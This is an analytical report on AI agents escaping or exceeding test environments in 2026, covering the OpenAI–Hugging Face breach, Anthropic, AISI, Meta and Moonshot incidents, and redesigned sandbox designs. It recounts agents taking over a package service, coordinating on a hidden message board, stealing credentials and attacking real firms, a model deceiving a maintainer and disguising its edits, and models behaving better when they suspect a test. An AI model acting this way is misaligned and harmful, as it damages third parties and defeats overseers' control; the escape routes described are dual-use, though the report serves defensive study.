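A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it would in real use. Siren's scenarios are designed to tempt models, which may make them easier to recognize as tests. *When an agent can escape*, an anonymous commentary (claudenews, 2026), reports that Anthropic cautions that its newer models may be holding back partly because they suspect they are in a test.

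Other tests suggest that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task that tempts models to cheat and added one line saying that it was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The line reduced cheating by Claude Fable 5.2 from 34% of runs to 7%, but made little difference to its predecessor, Fable 5.1 (57% to 53%). The work took a few days and covered only cheating in a single environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. But if models have only recently started to respond to signs of a test, older results would be more trustworthy than new ones, and models would appear to have improved more than they have.

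Anthropic also uses tools that read its models' internal states to look for suspicion that they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) summarizes the results of Anthropic's general behavior audits. In 43% of Mythos 5.2 transcripts, the model treated the situation as a test and this affected a choice it made. The figure was 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. Cheema criticizes Anthropic for offering little or no estimate of whether treating situations as tests made the models behave better or worse, or by how much.

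These figures are some evidence that suspicion does not explain all of the improvement on Siren. Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 were almost equally likely to act on a suspicion in the audits, yet Mythos 5.1's rate of misaligned use on Siren was at least eight times as high. The comparison is rough because the audits used different scenarios and a model may find Siren easier or harder to recognize.

A model's suspicion that it is in a simulation weakens good results more than bad ones. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied why Mythos 5 had tried to attack real people during a test at AISI. In replications, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They recommend counting bad behavior as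 important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. On that view, the 25.8% for Mythos 5 remains important evidence whatever the model believed, while the 0.6% to 1.6% for the newer models might be higher in real use.

### What made models stay inside

Anthropic tried three ways of keeping models in the weakened sandboxes without repairing the sandboxes. The simplest was to add a few sentences to the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's request. The added text named the type of sandbox and listed six rules, including one to stop and say so if the task needed something the model had not been given. This reduced how often models reached outside the sandbox by 68% to 96%, depending on the model. For the four newest models, the rate fell to about 2% or less.

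The researchers also gave the models a tool for reporting a weakness in the sandbox. Without the tool, a model that finds a weakness can either use it or ignore it, and ignoring it may mean failing the task. The rate at which models reached outside the sandbox was 7 to 33 percentage points lower with the tool.

Auto mode, which many of Anthropic's products already include, checks an agent's actions before they run. *AI Agent Escapes Hit 32% Without Guardrails* (Cross, 2026) reports that auto mode blocked 96% to 100% of the cases of misaligned use that Anthropic replayed. Anthropic also used Siren to tune auto mode, so that figure may overstate how well it would do on unfamiliar cases.

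With all three measures in place, models reached outside in 0% to 3.7% of scenarios. Misaligned use disappeared in five of the six models and fell to 0.1% in Mythos 5.

Clear rules made models less likely to use a gap but did not close it, so Faisal goes too far in concluding that they "do more than any wall". A written rule also protects best when everyone is honest. If an attacker gets text in front of the agent, or a user tells it to break out, containment again depends on what the model is able to do, and Mythos Preview got out of every container in SandboxEscapeBench at least once. According to 杨, Anthropic says that these measures do not replace configuring a sandbox correctly and repairing its flaws.

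Still, operators should describe the sandbox to the agent. This takes only a few sentences, and much of the reaching outside the sandbox in Siren seems to come from models that were unsure where the boundary was.

### From planted weaknesses to real use

Neither test gives the probability that an agent will leave its sandbox in ordinary use. Siren comes closer because its tasks are routine, but every scenario contains a gap and something attractive beyond it. If *w* is the share of real runs in which both are present, and *r* is the share of those in which the agent reaches outside, then the rate in real use is:

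*w* × *r*

Siren sets *w* to 1 and measures *r*. If *w* is really one in a thousand, an agent that reaches outside in 25% of Siren's scenarios would do so about once in 4,000 runs, and an agent with a misaligned-use rate of 1% would produce a case of misaligned use about once in 100,000. For a company with 10,000 runs a day, that means two or three agents outside the sandbox every day and a case of misaligned use every ten days. These numbers are only illustrative, because *w* depends on how well each operator maintains its sandboxes, and *r* may differ if real instructions are clearer or vaguer than Siren's.

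Claudenews argues that Siren is closer to normal work than it looks, because agents in real use often get stuck without a password and have something nearby that would help. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) provides some support for this. It describes cases in which Claude worked around a restriction to reach data that required a payment or an access token. Anthropic says these and similar cases had minimal real-world effects.

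Another weakness of Siren is that Anthropic uses it to test its own models. Anthropic designed the scenarios, decided what counted as a reasonable reading of each task, and chose what to publish. It now runs Siren on every new Claude model before deployment, which gives it a reason to train models to do well on Siren specifically. However, it did publish an unflattering rate of 25.8% for one of its models. Siren's published results cover only Claude, so they don't show whether other companies' models are more or less likely to leave. SandboxEscapeBench is better in this respect because a government institute helped build it, it covers models from several developers, and anyone can run the public version.

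According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, tests of hacking skill are unusually likely to produce this kind of behavior because they reward a model for probing its surroundings and getting around obstacles, and because testers run them many thousands of times. A model can also get out of a sandbox without trying to. In the incidents during such tests that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, Claude reached real systems but never deliberately tried to escape, so making Claude less inclined to escape would not have prevented them.

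## What went wrong in the test environments that failed in 2026?

In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and AISI each disclosed that AI agents had acted against real organizations or people during tests of the agents' hacking skills. A US security firm reported that a model from the Chinese company Moonshot had also got out of its test environment. OpenAI's case was a breach of isolation because its agents broke through an existing boundary. In most of the other cases, someone had left internet access open by mistake, so the agents could get online without breaking through a boundary.

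### What OpenAI's environment was meant to allow

OpenAI's main incident happened during ExploitGym, a test in which an agent receives a program with a known flaw and must build a working attack. The agent proves success by retrieving a hidden string called a flag. OpenAI runs tests like this before releasing a model to decide which safeguards the model needs. During these tests, it switches off its classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests in its products, because they would hide what the model can do.

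OpenAI's August technical report describes the intended setup. Each run had its own container with a command line and other ordinary tools, and separate network rules determined what the container could contact. Some jobs were supposed to have no internet access. But agents often need to install software packages, and OpenAI did not want its containers to download them from public registries, so it hosted a package service inside its research network. Agents could contact the service, which could contact the internet to fetch packages.

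OpenAI was in effect relying on Lampson's looser rule, which allows a confined program to call an unconfined one that the customer trusts. Every container's isolation depended on the package service passing on only packages, yet OpenAI was testing how well the agents using that service could find flaws in software.

The service also connected agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart. Many runs shared one credential for it, and the service did not hide its users from one another. Agents could therefore notice other agents' downloads before any of them tried to communicate, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Two of these investigators work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices.

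### From a note in May to a break-in in July

The problems began during training, weeks before the July tests. On May 8, OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent an impossible task. The agent had to complete a spreadsheet using linked files, which it could not open because its sandbox had no internet access. It tried and failed to make the package service fetch the files, but in the process it left a file of its own on the service. Four days later, an agent that was missing a protein database deliberately left a note there: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes the next day and began adding their own.

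The agents left notes using the credential that OpenAI had given them, so doing this did not defeat any control. By May 26, however, agents had broken through a control by using a flaw in the package service to reach the internet, partly with information from the notes. On June 26, agents in an ExploitGym run made themselves administrators of the service and kept that access for more than a week. On July 4, their heavy use of the service made it stop working.

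OpenAI took the service offline on July 5, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the routes it knew about. Rebuilding the service also erased the notes. Hacking tests resumed on July 7. On July 8, agents found a new place on the service to leave messages and a new way through it to the internet. The main model involved had been in training while the first message board existed, which may explain why its agents built another so quickly.

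On July 9, an agent took control of the virtual machine around its container and tried to connect to the internet from there. OpenAI's network filter blocked the connection, so the agent went through the package service, which the filter allowed it to contact. The filter had worked as designed, and the failure came from the exception OpenAI had made for packages.

The next day, an agent found 14 sets of user credentials on the public internet for Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and posted them to the message board. Agents had inferred that Hugging Face might hold material about their test. Between July 11 and July 13, they combined the credentials with flaws in Hugging Face's systems to get into the servers that run its live service.

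OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 1,200 used the main message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 took part in the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model never intended for release. OpenAI had trained this model to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model.

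Hugging Face noticed the intrusion itself and cut off access on July 13. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, attributed the attack to an autonomous system of agents, but the company did not know which model was behind it. On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On July 19, an alert about unusual credential use led OpenAI to look into its own tests. On July 20, it found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced some of them after the attack. OpenAI disclosed its involvement on July 21.

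### Warnings that did not stop the tests

OpenAI's staff saw signs of the problem at least three times before the attack. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and also found cases of forbidden internet access. On June 27, a monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the research network. The responders traced this to an ExploitGym run and found that its agents were using the package service to exchange messages and to reach other systems. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

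The third warning was the outage. On July 5, responders found an administrator account that no person had authorized, along with unauthorized changes to the service's configuration. They treated this as a serious security incident and repaired what they found. But OpenAI says the leaders of the response did not know about the message board or understand what communication between agents meant. Tests therefore resumed after two days, while agents could still reach the package service and the service could still reach the internet.

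Two groups of OpenAI's staff had already seen agents leaving messages, and one had linked this to ExploitGym a week before the outage, but the information did not reach the people who decided whether to restart. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI admits that it should have responded sooner to some early signals. It also says that its tools for monitoring models' written reasoning, which it used on much of its other work, were not running on these tests.

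Almost everything known about the warnings comes from OpenAI. The company set the scope of the outside investigation, which covered June 26 to July 13 and excluded OpenAI's safeguards and internal investigation. Nearly all the records that Wijk and colleagues examined date from July 7 or later. The records were so long that the investigators had to leave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, and they warn that a model that had taken part in the attack might give a flattering account of it.

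### Effects on Hugging Face and OpenAI

The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's live servers and took full control of at least one machine. They also gained administrator-level access to a cluster, a group of servers managed together. They copied four private code repositories, some private datasets, and credentials for services including the company's cloud accounts and internal messaging. Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had tampered with its public models and datasets. It rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and reported the attack to law enforcement.

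To investigate the attack, Hugging Face first sent records of it to other companies' commercial models, but safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, an open model that it could run on its own computers.

The damage extended to other companies' customers. The agents used an account at a storage service that OpenAI does not name, and took over a customer's application on the cloud service Modal. The Decoder reports that the agents compromised credentials on four platforms besides Hugging Face.

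OpenAI says that the incident did not affect its customers' data or its products. But after Hugging Face had shut the agents out, agents kept working on OpenAI's own network. By July 19, they had administrator control of a research cluster and access to tokens for the service that stores its secrets. Some of their changes may have exposed a small part of OpenAI's internal systems to the internet. Responders rebuilt the cluster and removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created. OpenAI later removed the package service from these environments and stopped running the research model.

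The agents gained nothing on the test. Within hours of setting up the main message board, they had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But some had read the published description of ExploitGym and concluded that the scoring program would also check whether they had used the intended flaw. They spent days looking for a way to pass that check, which OpenAI's version of the test did not include.

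### Tasks that nobody had solved

ExploitGym has 898 tasks. Before the incident, 198 of them (22%) had never been answered correctly by any OpenAI model. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

Some of these tasks are probably impossible. The test's developers estimate that an agent cannot attack 30–40% of the programs through the intended flaw, because not every flaw gives an attacker a way in. That estimate is higher than 22%, perhaps because models solved some of the broken tasks in unintended ways.

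Impossible tasks alone were not enough to cause the attack. If OpenAI spread its agents evenly over the tasks, several thousand had an unsolved one, and most of those never used the message board. Time also mattered. OpenAI let some agents reason for far longer than its products allow, and agents that used more reasoning effort were more likely to join the attack. The two factors are hard to separate because an agent on an impossible task never finishes.

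OpenAI says that the agents were cheating by looking for solutions online, while the outside investigators, Wijk and colleagues, think that most wanted to learn how the scoring program worked. The investigators had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. It classified 97 as interested in the scoring program and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' records. These categories overlap so much that I consider the difference between the two accounts minor. The agents knew that the attack was outside their task, and some refused to take part for that reason. But of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined.

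### Anthropic's open test environment

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 runs, and it found six in which Claude had broken into real systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) groups these runs into three incidents. All three took place in environments from Irregular, a company that builds and helps run hacking tests for AI developers.

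In each case, Claude had to find a flag on another machine in a fictional network. According to the prompt, everything was a simulation and Claude had no internet access, but the connection was open because of what Anthropic calls a misunderstanding with Irregular. The prompt also did not specify which systems Claude was allowed to attack. Claude used basic, well-known techniques against the organizations it reached.

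The three models involved responded differently to signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach its fictional target, whose name matched the web address of a real company, so it attacked the real one. This happened in four runs. In each, the model's reasoning eventually recognized that the system was real, but it carried on. It reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data.
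- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Early on, it reasoned that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then decided that the internet it could see was simulated, partly because the date was in 2026. The package stayed up for about an hour and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages, and Claude used credentials from it to get further into that company's systems.
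- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It later noticed that the application had no connection to the exercise, concluded that it was real and stopped.

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of alignment, which is how well the models' behavior matches what their developers intend. Anthropic was cautiously optimistic because the newest of the three models was the one that had stopped.

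Anthropic began its review on July 23, stopped all hacking tests that day, and had identified all three incidents by July 24. But the earliest dated from April, so the evidence had been in its records for about three months. Anthropic had reached two of the affected organizations by the end of July, and neither had noticed anything.

### What Anthropic's September follow-up added

In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January 2026, also in an environment from Irregular. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. The July review missed the incident because the AI agents doing the search overlooked a set of runs that had internet access. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records of many kinds. Claude looked more closely at the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access and found nothing else as serious.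 The total is now seven runs, each with 10 to 34 hours of active work.

Anthropic also withdrew part of its July explanation. It had said that the models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. Anthropic says it should not have based that claim on the models' written reasoning alone. It now thinks the models interpreted evidence in ways that let them continue, and were willing to risk harm to finish the task.

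The evidence for this is strongest for Mythos 5. Anthropic restarted the model from various points in the record after editing what it could see. Making it clearer that the internet was real led the model to acknowledge possible harm more often, but did not meaningfully change its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of Mythos 5 shown single results from the run without the history were also much more likely to read them as signs of a real system.

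The model that had stopped its attack continued most of the time when Anthropic reran it from earlier points, so its decision to stop is less reassuring and may have been luck. Opus 4.7 looks somewhat better than it did in July. It had assumed that the real company was part of the exercise, and it went ahead much less often when Anthropic added hints that nobody had authorized the attack.

In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so roughly 30% of the time. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. Anthropic agreed to let METR investigate all four incidents and to give it access to Anthropic's records and staff.

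### AISI's deliberately open network

AISI's case fits neither category. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute deliberately gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and switched off the developers' classifiers. The agents ran in virtual machines, which kept them away from the institute's other systems, and none tried to break out.

AISI was comparing two simulated networks. It ran the exercise 122 times with seven models, and in 10 runs it found 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations. In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It created false identities to pressure the volunteer who maintained the project, and when somebody challenged it, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The volunteer refused the code. AISI found no resulting harm, but says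 that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions, spread over nine of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs (3%). However, the runs were not independent, because one agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. This resembles OpenAI's message board, except that the agents communicated through a public website.

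Some of the prompts contained mistakes that led agents to think they could solve the task only by going beyond its limits. AISI does not consider this a full explanation, because agents also misbehaved in runs where they had everything they needed. No one had given the agents rules for using the internet, either. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that AISI's longer technical report lists five possible contributing factors, including internet access and disabled safeguards.

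AISI found the problem much faster than OpenAI or Anthropic. The behavior began on July 25, and on the morning of July 28 the institute's general security monitoring flagged data leaving through a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff were reading the agent's activity within minutes and had stopped every run within an hour. AISI still counts the lack of monitoring designed for the test itself as one of its failings, because such monitoring might have caught the agents before they contacted anyone.

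### Meta, Moonshot and a second case at OpenAI

Meta disclosed on August 5 that one of its models had hacked another company during a test. Reuters (2026) reports that Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular that gave the model internet access. In a letter, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) identifies the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and asks about Meta's containment, its monitoring, and who approved reduced safeguards for the test. According to CyberInsider, Irregular told Reuters that the incident was the same problem that had affected Anthropic and was not a sandbox escape.

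OpenAI had a similar case, separate from the attack on Hugging Face. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that during a test with Irregular, OpenAI's models broke into a real website that had the same name as a fictional company. A source told Axios that the environments in these cases had internet access to make the tests realistic, but that Irregular and the developers had not fully agreed on how to run such tests. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement that neither side knew the connection was open. If the source is right, the mistake was more an incomplete agreement than a wrong setting.

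Four incidents at Anthropic, one at OpenAI and one at Meta occurred in Irregular's environments. Because all six may come from one faulty arrangement, they are weak evidence that developers in general configure their tests badly. They are better evidence about how the models behave, since the three companies trained their models separately and models from all three attacked real systems when the connection was open.

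Frontier Security, a US research firm, ran the test in which Moonshot's model, Kimi K3, got out, according to Reuters' *Chinese startup Moonshot's AI model breaks out of testing environment*. Frontier, which was using AISI's free testing software, Inspect, said that the model had bypassed its sandbox and that the firm had not intentionally allowed internet access. eSecurity Planet's *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* reports that Frontier called this a leak in the sandbox. AISI called the claims "inaccurate and irresponsible" and said that users have to configure the software themselves. The two therefore disagree about whether this was a misconfiguration, as AISI's account implies, or something closer to a breach. Insurance Journal (2026) contrasts the incident with the American cases, in which models also hacked outside organizations. But Kimi K3's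 weights are public, so Moonshot can't withdraw the model as OpenAI did with its own.

### The cases compared

| Case | Was a boundary in place? | Who ran the environment? | Time until the tester noticed | Safeguards off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Yes, and agents defeated it | OpenAI | 11 days after agents regained internet access on July 8; nearly eight weeks after they first had it | Classifiers, product instructions, review of actions, monitoring of reasoning |
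| Anthropic, four incidents | No, the connection was open by mistake | Irregular, with Anthropic | Up to about three months for the first three; about seven months for the fourth | Classifiers and misuse monitoring |
| OpenAI, test with Irregular | No, the connection was open by mistake | Irregular, with OpenAI | Unclear | "Reduced safeguards" |
| AISI | Yes around its own systems, and it held; internet access was deliberate | AISI | About three days | Classifiers |
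| Meta | No, the connection was open by mistake | Irregular, for Meta | Unclear | Reduced safeguards, according to the Senate letter |
| Moonshot's Kimi K3 | Disputed | Frontier Security | Unclear | Unclear |

OpenAI's 11 days end at the July 19 alert, and connecting that alert with Hugging Face took one more day. The count also excludes an earlier observation by staff, who saw forbidden internet access in late May. If that observation counts as detection, OpenAI noticed within days and then failed to act for almost two months.

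How long the incidents took to detect depended more on what people were monitoring than on how sophisticated the agents were. Anthropic's incidents involved the simplest attacks but took the longest to find, because nobody was checking those runs for contact with the outside world. AISI, by contrast, was monitoring traffic leaving its systems. Hugging Face had no reason to expect OpenAI's agents, but cut them off about two days after they first ran commands on its servers.

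Testers switched off at least some safeguards in every case for which the details are known. This is reasonable, because a filter that blocks hacking prevents testers from measuring how well a model can hack. But switching off safeguards leaves the environment as the main protection before the tester knows what the model can do.

### Too capable, or badly contained?

OpenAI calls the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot". It believes that models can now work around technical controls and cooperate through unapproved channels, and that other developers' models will soon be able to do the same. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, a column whose author's fiancé works at Anthropic, complains that few people seem ready to acknowledge what the incident implies. The opposite reading, closer to Ptacek's, is that the engineering was poor.

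Companies have an interest in how these incidents are explained, because a developer looks less careless, and its product more impressive, if its model defeated a good sandbox than if the sandbox was bad. A publicity stunt seems unlikely in the main incident, although Pinsent Masons reports that some commentators suspected one. Hugging Face discovered the attack and reported it to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible, and OpenAI's report contains embarrassing details, such as the advice on June 27 to let the run continue.

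Poor engineering explains most of what happened in the tests with Irregular. Using an open connection takes no special skill, and Anthropic says its incidents would not have occurred if the environments had been isolated as intended. The models' capability also affected the outcome, because they kept working for many hours and found something else to attack. A weaker model would probably have given up when it could not find its target, and the open connection might have gone unnoticed.

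AISI's explanation of its own case partly supports both readings. Nothing in the environment malfunctioned, but AISI had judged open internet access to be an acceptable risk with earlier models and says it did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved.

The breach at OpenAI is the best evidence that capability matters, because the agents found several flaws that the software's makers did not know about. OpenAI had tested its sandbox, and a weaker model might never have got out. The agents' capability explains the first escape, in May, better than the one in July. By July 5, OpenAI knew that agents had taken over the package service, and two days later it put agents back in an environment that still depended on that service. Repairing the service's known flaws was not enough, because the agents had already shown that they could find new ones.

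It remains uncertain whether ordinary good practice would have contained the research model. Giving each run its own credentials and a separate set of approved packages, with no live internet connection, would have closed the route the agents used and made it much harder for them to cooperate. The evidence from July 9 is mixed. Agents took control of the virtual machine around their containers, so that layer was not strong enough, but a plain network rule stopped one of them when it then tried to connect directly to the internet.

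## How should a test environment for capable models be isolated?

Since the incidents of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic have redesigned the environments where they test models for dangerous abilities. They are adding layers of protection and removing exceptions like the one that let OpenAI's agents reach the internet through the package service. Much of the work they have described is still under way.

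### Why these tests are a special case

When a model is used in a product, classifiers block dangerous requests, the model has standing instructions to stay within its task, and in some products a second model checks risky actions before they run. Tests of hacking skill run without the classifiers, so the environment has to contain whatever the model turns out to be able to do. Anthropic, which runs such tests this way, says that doing so "is safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained".

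After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI tried to measure how much difference the missing protections had made. It built a test of how often a model compromises systems outside its task during ExploitGym, and ran it with the instructions and harness of its coding product, Codex. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall to less than 1% of the rate with the short, generic instructions that OpenAI gives research models. Codex's reviewing model would also have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI checked. The 1% figure is probably the best case, but even a tenfold difference would mean that a model tries to get out of a test environment far more often than it would in the product.

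Testers don't have to turn off every safeguard, though. A classifier that blocks attacks hides the ability they want to measure, but monitoring for outside traffic and telling the model which targets are permitted do not. OpenAI's failed tests ran without monitoring of the models' reasoning, and Anthropic's had neither live monitoring nor a list of targets. Those omissions added risk without improving the measurements.

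### AISI's three axes

In August 2025, AISI released a set of sandboxing tools for Inspect, its free testing software. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* explains that existing sandboxes were too rigid for testing agents. Some could run Python code safely but cut the agent off from files or the internet, and testers often can't predict which tools an agent will need during a long task. The toolkit comes with a protocol that describes isolation along three axes:

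- **Tooling:** which tools the model can use, and whether it can run code.
- **Host:** how well the sandbox keeps the model from escaping to the machine underneath or damaging it.
- **Network:** which outside systems the model can contact, including the internet.

The tooling axis runs from a model that can only write text to one with an unrestricted command line. On the host axis, the toolkit offers containers and virtual machines. Its Docker Compose plugin runs a small group of containers and is the easiest to start with. The plugin for Kubernetes, which manages containers across many machines, can simulate more complex environments. The Proxmox plugin runs virtual machines, and AISI intends it for high-risk tests. The network axis runs from no connection, through a list of permitted destinations, to the open internet.

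Suppose one test asks a model written questions about dangerous chemistry, and another asks it to break into a simulated company. They might sit on the axes like this:

| Axis | Question-answering test | Hacking test |
|---|---|---|
| Tooling | No tools; the model only writes answers | A command line and freedom to run any code |
| Host | Hardly matters, because nothing the model writes runs | Virtual machines on hardware that holds nothing else of value |
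| Network | No connection | Only the simulated targets |

The question-answering test is so restricted on the first axis that the second barely matters. Restricting tools in the hacking test would spoil the measurement, so isolation on the other two axes has to be strict.

The boundary can also be somewhere the tester doesn't expect. AISI's *Sandboxing*, a guide for Inspect's users, explains that Inspect handles tool calls in its own main process, and that tools pass work such as shell commands into the sandbox. If a new tool runs code without passing it into the sandbox, that code runs outside every limit the tester has chosen.

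METR's testing platform, Hawk, which it built on Inspect, has two isolation levels, described in METR's *Isolation Levels*. At the "standard" level, a sandbox is usually an ordinary container, and each task specifies what the sandbox may contact. Hawk uses this level unless its operator or the tester chooses otherwise. At the "strict" level, the code runs without special privileges, normally behind gVisor or a microVM, and the tester specifies what it may contact. If a strict task requests internet access and the tester has allowed none, Hawk does not start it. A rule like this could have prevented the incidents at Anthropic, where Irregular's environments had a connection that Anthropic believed was closed, but only if Anthropic's own platform had run those environments.

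METR also warns about tools that run on an AI company's own servers, such as web search. The sandbox's network rules do not apply to these tools, so METR advises testers to treat them as network access. Adding web search to the chemistry test would therefore change its position on two axes, even if the sandbox itself still had no network connection.

In 2025, AISI was mainly concerned that agents would damage infrastructure by accident, and it was still researching defenses against models that deliberately attack their sandboxes. AISI's Engineering Playbook, a 2026 guide to its testing methods, keeps the principle of matching containment to the risk of the work. That principle works only if testers judge the risk correctly, and AISI misjudged it when it gave agents open internet access that summer.

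### OpenAI's redesigned environment

OpenAI's new design assumes that agents may take over any single workload, service or machine, perhaps through a previously unknown flaw. Each layer should therefore hold even if another fails.

All high-risk or untrusted model code has to run in a virtual machine, which is the innermost layer of isolation. Agents took over a virtual machine in July, so virtual machines need other strong layers around them.

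Two separate network controls operate outside the virtual machine, one at the sandbox and one in the cluster of machines that hosts it. They limit which systems an agent can contact, both inside and outside OpenAI. OpenAI is also adding controls to stop a workload or a compromised service from changing its own network rules. High-risk tests are no longer allowed to reach the internet directly or "transitively", meaning through another service that has a connection. The package service had provided such an indirect route.

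OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing the supporting services that high-risk tests can still contact. The one exception is a service that provides stored internet content to tests that need it. Other research can use it to fetch live pages, but only with case-by-case approval. Before the incident, OpenAI had a similar service meant to give agents controlled access to web content, and in May agents in an unrelated workload used it to create content on an outside website. Stored copies should be much safer than a live connection, but this service is still the part of the new design that most resembles the old package service.

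OpenAI also plans to have its own models attack these boundaries regularly. It says a single inspection is not enough because several harmless-looking changes made over a few days can combine to open a gap. Its security staff are doing the first assessments through their existing process, and continuous testing is still in development. One weakness is that the attacking model may be less capable than the next model OpenAI tests.

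OpenAI is collecting the same basic records of account, network and configuration activity across all its research environments. It is also installing sensors on host machines and setting up decoys that no legitimate program needs to access. It has extended its monitoring of models' reasoning and actions to the training and evaluation of its frontier models. OpenAI says its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face.

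The most severe alerts now page staff at any hour. If staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. On June 27, responders correctly traced an alert to an ExploitGym run and let the run continue. Under the new rule, they would have had to pause it because the alert was genuine.

OpenAI separately aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor finds something, so an hour could pass between the first sign and the pause. That would have been quick enough in July, but it might not be in other cases. The malicious package that Mythos 5 published was online for only about an hour, and 15 systems ran it. OpenAI is working on a way to stop tests automatically when nobody answers a page.

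The rule also depends on staff telling false alarms from real ones. In a different setting, Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed automated warnings about flawed training environments as false positives, so those environments stayed in use too long. If a monitor wrongly flagged one run in 1,000, a test with 30,000 agents would produce 30 false alarms, and staff would have an incentive to clear them quickly.

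### Anthropic's revised procedure

In August, Anthropic acknowledged that it had relied mostly on one protection, a correctly configured environment. It paused external tests of its unreleased models' hacking skills and briefly paused its own tests. It then wrote practices that it follows and that it asks outside testers to commit to if they work with unreleased models with reduced safeguards.

By default, each test should run in a hardened sandbox with no internet access. Its only outside connection should be to the service that runs the model, and the keys for that service should stay outside the sandbox. Someone has to verify this configuration before every evaluation. If a test needs the internet, Anthropic and the tester first have to determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes beyond its scope.

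Before a test begins, the model being tested should look for weaknesses in the sandbox, first by reading the configuration and then by trying to escape. It should be told to stop and report if it succeeds. People should supervise this check closely, keep it off the internet, and ideally run it inside a second sandbox, as AISI does in its escape benchmark. Using the same model means the sandbox is checked with about as much skill as it will face in the test. But if the model refuses to try, as GPT-5.2 often did in that benchmark, a weak sandbox would look secure.

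Testers should also confirm that each challenge has a solution, because agents on impossible tasks tend to look for another way to succeed. This is easy if someone has already solved the challenge, but the most informative tests of a new model are often those that no earlier model could solve. For example, nobody could say exactly which of the unsolved tasks in ExploitGym were impossible.

Every prompt should state the permitted targets, actions and network boundaries as instructions. "You should not access the internet" is better than "You do not have internet access" because it still applies if somebody has left a connection open. The second statement would then be false, and a model that found the connection would have reason to treat the real internet as part of the simulation.

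During the test, a monitor configured with the permitted scope tracks the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic. If the model goes outside that scope, the monitor alerts a person and ends the run. For its internal tests, Anthropic built a classifier that blocks escape attempts before the harness carries them out. Anthropic had previously watched some high-risk tests live, but for most it had only reviewed a sample of records afterwards. It made a modified version of the classifier for use in training, because a model that learns from being caught might learn to avoid the monitor.

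Anthropic also searched the records of its recent internal tests. It found no case in which a model had broken out of its sandbox software to reach outside resources. It found several misconfigurations that models had used, but none had led to a compromise of outside systems. Since the mistakes were not limited to Irregular's environments, this supports checking the configuration before every test.

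### Why layers have to fail independently

Suppose that a sandbox and a network control each fail in 1 run in 1,000. If their failures are independent, the probability that both fail in the same run is:

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000

Over 10,000 runs, a single layer would fail about ten times. The chance that both layers would fail together even once is about 1%.

Now suppose that both layers depend on one service, and that an agent that takes over this service gets past both. If each layer fails separately with probability *p* and the service fails with probability *s*, the probability of getting out is:

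*s* + (1 − *s*) × *p*²

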